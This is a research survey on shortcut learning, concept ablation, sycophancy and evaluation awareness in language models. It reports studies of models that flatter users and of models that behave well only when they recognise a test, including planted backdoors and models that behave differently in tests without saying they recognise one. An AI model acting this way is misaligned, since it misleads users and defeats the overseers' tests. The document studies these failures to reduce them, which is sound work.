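The MiMu method doesn't require a list of shortcuts. It trains a first transformer with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. A second transformer then learns to imitate the first while a random 10% to 20% of its attention positions are masked, which makes it harder for the second transformer to depend on one region of an image or a few words. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% on photographs with scrambled backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with scrambled watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both scrambled.

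The results on text were more mixed. One task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, which models often judge by how many words the questions share. On test pairs with many shared words, MiMu raised accuracy from 23.2% to 54.6% when the meanings differed. When the meanings matched, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 69.8%, because judging by shared words gives the right answer on those pairs.

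### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Editing the data requires knowing which part of an input to change. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead blocks a concept inside the model. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) tests this method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The model can fit the training data either by learning to write insecure code specifically or by becoming malicious in general.

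The method has three steps:

1. Researchers look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. One technique, principal component analysis, finds the main directions in which fine-tuning has changed the activations. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers read the texts that most strongly activate each direction and select those related to, for example, violence or illegal activity.
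2. They fine-tune the original model again while projecting out these directions. If $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concepts, each activation vector $h$ becomes
$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (v_i \cdot h)\,v_i .$$
The projection also applies to the gradients, so training can't reduce the loss by using these directions at that point in the model.
3. They stop projecting when training ends and use the model normally. It has learned the task from the concepts that remained available.

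With principal components, this reduced the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral Small 24B. The researchers summarise the improvement as tenfold. The models still wrote insecure code, as they had been trained to. They were much less misaligned than models that had seen fewer training examples but wrote equally insecure code, so the method did more than limit learning. Directions the researchers chose by reading examples worked better than random directions or the largest ones.

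The same method, ablation, can work even when an unwanted signal gives the right answer in every training example. In one task, models had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but a stereotype about gender and profession always led to the same choice as the grammar. In another, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions with matching answers, and the model was supposed to answer only one of them. When the researchers reversed the correlation in testing, ablation raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Because no training example distinguished the intended signal from the unwanted one, that information had to come from the people who decided which directions were unwanted.

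Not every pair of questions worked. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, an earlier workshop paper by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), lists 10 successes in 16 combinations of questions in its proceedings abstract. The abstract that Casademunt and colleagues posted on the conference website lists 12. kh4dien and colleagues describe one failure that paired a question about subject-verb agreement with one about pronouns. They had difficulty finding features that represented one concept without the other.

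These tasks mostly test whether blocking one unwanted concept is enough to make the model use the intended one. They don't include a second planted shortcut that could replace the blocked one. kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn a different unwanted behaviour even if the ablation is perfect. For emergent misalignment, they also expect adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better when such data are available.

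Kei, a commenter on their post, pointed out that work on "persona vectors" achieves similar results by adding the unwanted direction during training instead of ablating it. Both interventions may work by reducing the pressure on the model's weights to produce the concept, since ablation makes the concept useless for lowering the loss and addition supplies it, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

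### Why one concept may need several removals

A single signal in the input can affect many directions in a model's activations. Iterative nullspace projection, an older method for removing information such as gender from representations of text, was designed for this problem. It trains a linear classifier to predict that information from the activations, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new classifier can do no better than guessing. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) suggests nullspace projection as a possible guide for dealing with several shortcuts at once.

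Suppose two activations both record whether an answer agrees with the user, as +1 or −1 plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The best linear classifier gives the first activation four times as much weight and is right 98.7% of the time. After researchers project out that classifier's direction, a new classifier can still be right 77% of the time, so they need a second round. Projecting out the difference between the average activations for answers that agree and answers that don't would remove all the linear information in one step. The number of removals depends on how researchers choose the directions and how the model stores the concept.

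Removing the average difference doesn't always work either. A model might represent agreement along direction $u$ when the user asks about facts, and along a perpendicular direction $v$ when the user asks for feedback on an essay. If both kinds of question are equally common, the average difference lies along $u+v$. Projecting it out leaves $(u-v)/2$ in the first case and $(v-u)/2$ in the second, each 71% as long as the original. A linear classifier trained on both kinds of question would not detect agreement, because the two remainders cancel out. A network that also represents the kind of question could still recover it.

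Some internal copies may stay inactive until others are removed. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found redundant features related to refusal in two language models that stayed dormant until earlier features were suppressed. A list of active features in an unmodified model can therefore be incomplete.

### Two kinds of redundancy

Redundancy among signals in the world and redundancy in how a model represents one signal require different fixes. If agreement and confident style both predict approval, making agreement uninformative still leaves confident style as a predictor. If the model represents agreement in five directions, projecting out one leaves four that carry the same signal. Randomising agreement in the training data would make all five useless at once, because the signal they carry would no longer predict approval. With four unwanted signals and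 five directions for each, developers might need to make four changes to the data or project out 20 directions.

Bad behaviour can persist after an ablation because the model still has access to the removed signal through another route, or because it relies on a different signal. Editing the input can help distinguish the two. If an assistant's answers still change when only the user's stated belief changes, the model still has access to agreement with the user. If they no longer depend on that belief but do depend on how confident an answer sounds, a different signal is responsible. This test works only for signals that developers have thought of and can edit separately. The experiments with planted signals met that condition by design, but ImageNet's watermark became testable only after Li and colleagues noticed it.

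## What makes sycophancy hard to exclude?

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Developers can't simply penalise agreement, because a good assistant agrees with users who are right. This makes sycophancy harder to exclude than reliance on the background of a bird photograph, which developers can randomise without losing anything they want.

Agreement would predict approval even if graders didn't enjoy flattery. Suppose a grader checks every fact and approves only correct answers. If users are right in 95% of their claims, an assistant that always agrees still earns 95% approval. Under the additive rule, agreement would then have a strength of 2.94, and any pleasure graders took in hearing "you're right" would add to that.

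### What people's preferences reward

In an early attempt to measure this, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train assistants. People had marked the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, empathetic, authoritative or in line with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the human choice from these comparisons:

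$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is +1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight.

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though being authoritative was sometimes more predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, all else equal.

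A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a regression weight of only 0.24, so neutralising any one feature would remove little of what the raters rewarded. Suppose truthfulness, matching the user's beliefs and sounding authoritative each had this weight. A truthful response would tie with one that matched the user's beliefs, and would lose 56% of the time if the other response also sounded more authoritative. Neutralising belief-matching would only bring the two back to a tie. The regression can't show which of these features a model would learn, and it covers only features the researchers listed. Later methods search for features automatically.

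Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsements, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction were true, so something other than truth explains why one kind did better. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another preference model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

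Later work found that much of the reward for agreement is deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to judge both how far a response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than its rival did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points. HH-RLHF is the dataset that Sharma and colleagues sampled, Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment uses annotators from five countries.

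| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The last row comes closest to a set of distinguishing examples. In that row, the Chatbot Arena votes strongly favour agreement, while the Community Alignment choices lean slightly against it. Adding more Chatbot Arena votes like these would make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so any estimate of how much sycophancy each would produce is an inference.

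### How OpenAI's changes combined

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how changes that seem acceptable individually can be harmful in combination. OpenAI normally tests many small training adjustments independently, then combines them in one model and evaluates that model. This update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. According to the company's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

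Simple addition can produce this result. Suppose that when a user is mistaken, the main reward scores a correction 1.0 points higher than an endorsement, and that three changes each reduce this lead by 0.4 points. The correction still leads by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, but after all three the endorsement leads by 0.2. Developers who tested the changes one at a time would see the correction ahead in every test and approve all three.

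OpenAI evaluated the combined model but had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because of positive signals from users. In its first statement, quoted on its developer forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its later account, it was less certain about the causes. It said that user feedback probably amplified the shift and that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Because the company reversed the whole update at once, the rollback couldn't show which changes were responsible.

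### Sycophancy before preference training

Better preference data may not be enough, because models can be sycophantic before they see any. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. On a test of social sycophancy, such as validating users who ask for advice, the models' scores rose from 41–53% before supervised fine-tuning to 75–84% after it. Preference training then changed the scores by at most four percentage points.

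Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase came from a different stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which raised OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

Tests of sycophancy don't all measure the same thing. One test counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and all three models did worst on it before any fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such rates don't separate how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Some sensitivity to users' suggestions may date from pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026)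 cites work in which a suggested answer began to affect OLMo-2 within a few billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

If a model is already inclined to agree with users before preference training, labels that fit agreement and correctness equally well would not be enough to rule out sycophancy. In the mixture analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues, when two strategies tie, the one with more initial weight prevails.

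### When the user is always right

The cleanest test case uses no preference data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Gemma 2 on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. A model that checked the proposal would therefore always give the same response as one that simply agreed with it.

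The model got better at finding greatest common divisors and at taking remainders, a related operation which did not appear in the problems. But it also began to confirm wrong answers. The researchers counted only cases where the model gave the correct answer when asked directly, so ignorance can't explain the result. Sycophancy also increased on other mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on capital cities and medical advice, although the training data contained no sycophantic responses.

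The researchers then tried to keep the mathematical gains without the sycophancy, using a limited set of examples in which the assistant corrected users who were wrong about capital cities.

| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Trains on the corrections along with the mathematics | Not enough to prevent sycophancy |
| Upweighting | Gives the corrections more weight in training | Prevents sycophancy only at a cost in mathematical performance |
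| KL penalty | Penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the corrections | Promising trade-off |
| Representation constraint | Keeps the model's activations on the corrections close to the original ones | Promising trade-off |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each update that would affect the corrections | Best trade-off |
| Safe LoRA | Restricts updates to directions associated with earlier alignment training | Poor |

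Gradient projection resembles ablation, but it changes weight updates instead of activations. It removes the part of each update that lies along the gradient for the corrections, so a small training step leaves the loss on the corrections unchanged, to a first approximation. The ranking of the remedies is uncertain because results varied widely across each remedy's six training runs.

Corrections about capital cities did not protect the model against sycophancy on greatest common divisors; only corrections about greatest common divisors did. A model can fit both datasets by correcting users about capitals and agreeing with them about arithmetic, just as a classifier could fit the extra examples in the August 2026 study with the rule "Spanish or code". Developers may therefore need distinguishing examples close to every subject where they want the assistant to check users' claims. Azarbal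 and colleagues also point out that a person reading the biased dataset could have predicted the problem, which may not be true of subtler data.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Consistency training takes a different approach: it teaches the model to act the same way whether or not the user's opinion is in the prompt. Developers write each question twice, once plainly and once with a cue such as "I think the answer is B". The original model answers the plain version, and training then makes that response more likely for the version with the cue. If $y$ is the response to the plain prompt and $x_{\text{cue}}$ is the prompt with the cue, the loss is

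$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x_{\text{cue}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the response. Nobody has to know the correct answer. Because the model wrote $y$ without seeing the cue, and the cue points to a randomly chosen option, the cue carries no information about the training target. This has the same effect as randomising the background in every photograph.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method and applied it to GPT-3.5. Training on prompts that suggested an answer reduced the influence of such suggestions by 86% on new tasks. It also reduced the influence of eight other cues by an average of 37%, but the effect varied widely by cue. The reduction was 66% for a user asking "Are you sure?", 11% for an argument in the prompt for a wrong answer, and 5% for the order of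 the options. Some of the benefit came from training the model on its own responses, because doing this with prompts that contained no cues reduced the influence of suggested answers by 28% and that of the other cues by 12%.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) compares two ways of training a model to ignore a user's suggested answer. One matches the model's responses to prompts with and without the suggestion, and the other matches its internal activations. Both reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and matching responses did not lower accuracy on a standard knowledge test. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers copied activations from the plain prompt into a small model while it read the prompt with the suggestion. Copying them at every layer raised the share of questions on which the model resisted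 the suggestion from 49% to 86%, but copying them at a single layer raised it only to 65%. The user's opinion seems to affect the answer through several internal routes, similar to the redundant directions that can make ablation fail.

Consistency training helps only if the model behaves well on the plain prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used greatest-common-divisor problems in which users were always right to make models sycophantic. Consistency training then increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points when it matched activations and 10.0 points when it matched responses, although the second increase was not statistically significant because results varied too much between runs. Africa and Mani explain that these models often gave sycophantic responses even to the plain prompts, so consistency training reinforced the sycophancy. Averaged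 over several consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

### Matching rates instead of responses

A response to a prompt without the cue never mentions it, so a model that learns to copy the whole response learns to ignore the cue and also not to mention it. Not mentioning the cue may be easier to learn. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem and proposes a method that does not constrain the wording of responses.

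Their method samples 128 responses to each version of a question and measures how often the model picks the option that the cue suggests. If that rate is $p$ with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ without it, each response to the prompt with the cue receives the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response picks the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the cue raises the rate from 5% to 40%. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The reward depends only on the final choice, so a response can discuss the user's suggestion and reject it without penalty.

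Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on prompts that contained an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them with that cue and five others. The older method reduced the influence of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching reduced the cues' influence on GPT-OSS on average. The older method made GPT-OSS more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation.

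The researchers also looked at questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the suggested option. On these questions, both models mentioned the cue much less often after training with the older method, even for untrained kinds of cue. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of untrained cues, though GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less. The older method would therefore remove useful evidence for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer.

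Some of these switches happen by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If training had removed most of the cue's real influence, a larger share of the remaining switches would be accidental, which could explain why the model mentioned the cue less often. But this can't easily explain the GPT-OSS result, where the older method reduced mentions of the untrained cues without reducing their average influence. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from two fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for the older method, but it had to generate 16,384 responses to them.

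### What could still reward flattery?

Even if developers made users' stated opinions completely uninformative, an assistant might still use a user's identity, mood or writing style to infer what they want to hear. It could also please them through warmth or praise without endorsing any particular claim.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested some of these signals in 14 finished models. They varied what came before the user's message and measured inappropriate agreement, meaning responses that fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

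| Added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 points |
| A profile of someone else | Little change |
| A long conversation reflecting a user's personality | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | −1.5 points |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points. The average rate also varied with the user's apparent attitude. With nothing added, it was 34.2% when users seemed unreceptive to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. The messages still contained the users' claims, so these results show that identity and attitude change how a model responds to an opinion, not that they cause flattery when the user states no opinion.

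Evidence conflicts on which other kinds of pressure sway models most. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that a bare assertion of the wrong answer had more effect on models that process images and text than appeals to authority or to what other people think did. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that flattery and status were the strongest triggers, and that different pressures act through different internal pathways. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites work in which claimed expertise had a negligible effect. These findings don't support a single ranking of signals that developers could work through.

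There is some direct evidence that rewarding a pleasant manner can train a model to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B using a language model that scored its responses by these instructions. For all 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often than when it was trained towards the opposite value, by an average of 3.0 points. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen ones gave mixed results. The experiment also doesn't isolate tone, because some of the instructions rewarded agreement outright. The instructions for supportiveness, for example, favoured responses that "validate their views".

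It is still an inference that flattery would move to these other signals once developers neutralised stated opinions. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, training against one cue made models less sensitive to most others, which is the opposite of substitution. But the experiment used consistency training, which copies the model's existing behaviour and doesn't reward pleasing anyone, so the model had no incentive to find a replacement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a method closer to this case. It keeps preference training but prevents any increase in agreement with the user's stance, and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. If raters also reward praise or reassurance, that constraint alone would not remove the incentive to provide them.

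A user's identity and emotional state are also harder to neutralise than a stated opinion, because a good answer often depends on them. A beginner needs a simpler explanation than an expert, and someone who is grieving may need a gentler one. Training an assistant to give everyone the same response would remove these useful differences. Rate matching could require the assistant to correct a false belief equally often for all these users while letting the wording vary. However, Imran and colleagues have tested it only on cues they could delete from the prompt.

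## What makes evaluation awareness hard to exclude?

Developers can delete a user's stated opinion from the prompt and compare the answers. The signs that a conversation is a test are more scattered, and developers may not know all of them. A model can recognise a test from a company's artificial name, emails that all lead to the same temptation, a project folder with no history, or a question laid out like an exam. Recognising a test from such signs is called evaluation awareness, and a model could do this every time without behaving any differently.

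Researchers can check whether a model writes that it is being tested, ask it to tell tests from real use, or search its activations for the distinction. These measures often disagree. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an early version of the model spontaneously mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the Institute asked the models to classify situations as tests or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors. Training had apparently made the model mention the distinction more often without making it better at drawing it.

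Models may distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones before fine-tuning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations of each of six open models that separated ordinary user prompts from prompts in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the direction correctly ranked a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, more than 70% of the time. Checkpoints from each training stage were available for two of the models, and both already had such a direction after pretraining. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and a prompt's position along the direction barely predicted which responses did.

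### Why "behave well when tested" fits the training

Developers can reward only the behaviour they score, and they score much of a model's safety behaviour in constructed scenarios. If every scored case contains signs of a test, a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it sees those signs give the same outputs and earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues' analysis of strategies that earn equal reward suggests that whichever strategy had more initial weight would prevail.

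Each sign of a test is an unwanted signal because it predicts whether the model's behaviour will be scored, and so whether behaving well will earn a reward. To distinguish a model that behaves well in general from one that behaves well only when it detects a test, developers need scored cases without these signs. Such cases are difficult to build for the behaviour that worries developers most, because ordinary use rarely offers an opportunity for it.

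The possible damage depends on how well a model can recognise tests. Suppose it is right with probability $q$, both in tests and in real use. If it behaved well whenever it thought it was being tested and badly otherwise, it would behave badly in a fraction $1-q$ of tests and a fraction $q$ of real cases. The difference between the two rates is $2q-1$, which is 80 percentage points at 90% accuracy and 20 points at 60%.

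Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, gives a general limit:

$$\Delta \le B\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in average harm between tests and deployment, $B$ is the greatest possible harm in one case, and $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information between everything the model observes, $Z$, and whether it is in a test, $R$. If tests and real cases are equally common and a single yes-or-no sign is right 60% of the time, $I(Z;R)$ is about 0.02 nats (units like bits, but based on natural logarithms) and the limit on $\Delta$ is about 20% of $B$, which matches the simple calculation. The limit describes the worst a model could do with the information, and a model that ignores the signs has $\Delta = 0$.

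### Making one cue realistic leaves the others

Suppose a model can use four signs to tell whether it is being tested. Each sign is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Developers make the tests realistic in one respect at a time, and each change makes the corresponding sign no more accurate than chance.

| Informative signs left | Best possible accuracy at recognising tests | Largest possible gap in bad behaviour |
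|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.6% | 79.2 points |
| 3 | 89.6% | 79.2 points |
| 2 | 80.0% | 60.0 points |
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 points |

If a model decides whether it is being tested by a majority vote of four equally reliable, independent signs, removing one sign does not make it less accurate. A fourth sign can help only by breaking ties, and three signs never tie. Real signs will differ in strength and share errors, but developers could still make their tests more realistic and see no change in how often a model recognises them.

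Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separately varied whether a prompt came from a test and whether it was laid out like a benchmark question. The paper used two linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained on the usual comparison between benchmark questions and casual user requests, and the other on all four combinations of source and layout. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

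| Prompt | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual user request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opening line from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe had learned the layout, and rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it. The second probe's success is harder to interpret. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset instead. The same doubt applies to Heidari and colleagues' result, because user conversations and honesty benchmarks differ in many ways besides their purpose.

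Probes show what information is available, but measuring its effect on behaviour requires holding the request fixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) did this by adding one of five notes to otherwise identical prompts. One note stated that a red team was scoring the conversation as a safety evaluation, and another mentioned only routine logging. The explicit test note shifted the behaviour score by 13.8 on harmful requests and 3.9 on benign ones, compared with a note describing ordinary deployment and averaged over four models and six languages. An open announcement is the strongest possible cue, so subtler cues probably have smaller individual effects.

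The UK AI Security Institute examined a test's environment separately from its task (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it to run tasks taken from its staff's real use. When asked to pick the simulated session from a pair, most models did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model tested could still tell the simulation from real use. The models often cited the high stakes in their reasoning.

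Souly and colleagues consider this kind of recognition partly unavoidable, because developers probably don't yet use models for such sensitive work. It would matter less if the same tasks also occurred in deployment, because models would be just as suspicious there.

Two repairs can also complement each other. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied automated audits, in which one model plays the users and tools that another model interacts with. They showed the audited model an audit transcript and a real conversation and asked which looked more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the audit half the time. Having the auditor revise each action using the audited model's own criticism raised the share of audits chosen from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1%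 to 6% for GPT-5.5. For coding tasks, they also placed the model inside a real coding tool, so that its instructions and tool descriptions matched deployment. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone for every model, as one would expect if they repaired different cues. The models still usually judged real conversations more realistic than the improved audits.

### Suppressing awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

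Anthropic instead intervened inside the model and left the tests unchanged. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final one and look for features that had become more active on tests of misalignment. The four that stood out represented fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and text about rationalism and AI safety. The researchers then steered the model away from each of these features and from six related ones, such as "living in a simulation or dream". They also steered it away from four directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

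The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced these mentions, but only some of the directions affected the model's behavior.

| Test | Remarks about a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed |
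|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features, which reduced remarks about testing by a smaller amount and caused no misaligned actions. The increases were therefore not just a result of disturbing the model. In a separate set of longer audits, two directions, the "fake or suspicious content" feature and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, raised several kinds of concerning behaviour at once. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

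The results are consistent with the model representing tests in several partly separate ways. Anthropic suggests that some features may be involved in talking about tests and others in recognising them. If the features can substitute for one another, suppressing one at a time would understate how much the model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests. The figures could overstate this dependence if a steering direction also carried information about ethical behaviour. Anthropic considers this less likely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct.

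Even at its worst, the steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time on the honeypots and over 40% on research sabotage. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement between the two models. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, which suggests that later training also improved behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising a test.

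### Training a model to hide the setting from itself

Steering, like concept ablation, requires someone to choose the directions. Santos-Grueiro's method, regime-blind fine-tuning, needs only examples labelled by setting. A small network, the probe, learns to predict the setting from the activations of the model's last layer. Meanwhile, the model learns both to do its task and to produce activations that make the probe fail. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly training pushes the model to defeat the probe. In principle, this covers every cue, including ones nobody has listed, because it targets the conclusion the cues support, namely which setting the model is in.

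Santos-Grueiro tried it on two models with three planted failures. In the first failure, the model agreed with a false claim when the user was a flat-earther but not when the user was a scientist. In the second, it wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year. In the third, it revealed a memorised secret only in debug mode. The scans raised $\alpha$ gradually to 1.

| Planted failure | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
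|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a flat-earther | Stopped only near $\alpha = 1$, although the probe had failed from about 0.5 | Stopped near 0.38 while the probe still worked, then returned |
| Insecure code in a trigger year | Never stopped, and the probe kept working | Stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned, with no clean failure of the probe |
| Revealing a secret in debug mode | Stopped near 0.83, as the probe failed | Stopped, returned and stopped again, with no clean failure of the probe |

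Only the secret in Qwen matched the theory, with the information and the failure disappearing together. In the flat-earth case, Qwen still acted on a distinction that the probe could no longer detect. The probe reads one position in one layer, so the information could have reached the output in a form the probe couldn't decode. Llama's failures returned under stronger pressure, and Santos-Grueiro suggests that the model may have re-encoded the setting by another route. Ablation has a similar problem when a model stores several copies of one signal.

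The measurements are coarse because each failure was scored on a fixed prompt and was usually either present or absent. The settings stood in for testing and deployment, and each was marked by a single obvious cue. With real tests, developers would have to collect examples that differ in whether they are tests but not in layout or topic. Otherwise the probe might learn to detect layout, as in Devbunova's experiment, and the model would learn to hide information about layout instead.

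### Removing the words

A simpler response is to discard the test runs in which a model remarks on being tested and trust the rest. This works only if the model always says so when it recognises a test, and if enough runs remain. On Anthropic's research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in every run, so none would remain. On the honeypots, fewer than 20% of runs would remain, and they would probably be the least typical ones.

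Developers could also train a model to stop making these remarks. In a second August 2026 study, researchers did this to two models that others had trained to act differently in tests. When it recognised a test, the first model added type hints, which are optional notes about the kind of data a program handles, and the second became extremely sycophantic. The researchers took reasoning texts, made a copy of each without its remarks about testing or deployment, and trained the models to prefer the copy. These texts contained no type hints or sycophancy, and the researchers measured the result with new cues.

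During training, the first model's remarks about testing fell from 22% to nearly zero when a test cue was present. Its use of type hints fell from 14% to 3% with the cue and from 6% to 1% without it, so the gap between tests and real use shrank from 8 points to 2. In the second model, remarks about testing fell from 99% to 67%, but sycophancy under test cues stayed between 86% and 89%. The second model's reasoning also became a worse guide to its behaviour: when it treated a test as real use, 19% of its responses were sycophantic before training and 69% were afterwards.

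The researchers attribute the difference to part of the second model's original training, which had taught it to become sycophantic in tests without reasoning first, so the cue could trigger the behaviour directly. They don't know which of the two models is closer to systems that pick up such habits naturally. The training also damaged both models, which more often ran out of space before finishing a response.

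In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use type hints and resampled their reasoning until it contained no detectable remark about testing. One model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests than in deployment, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often.

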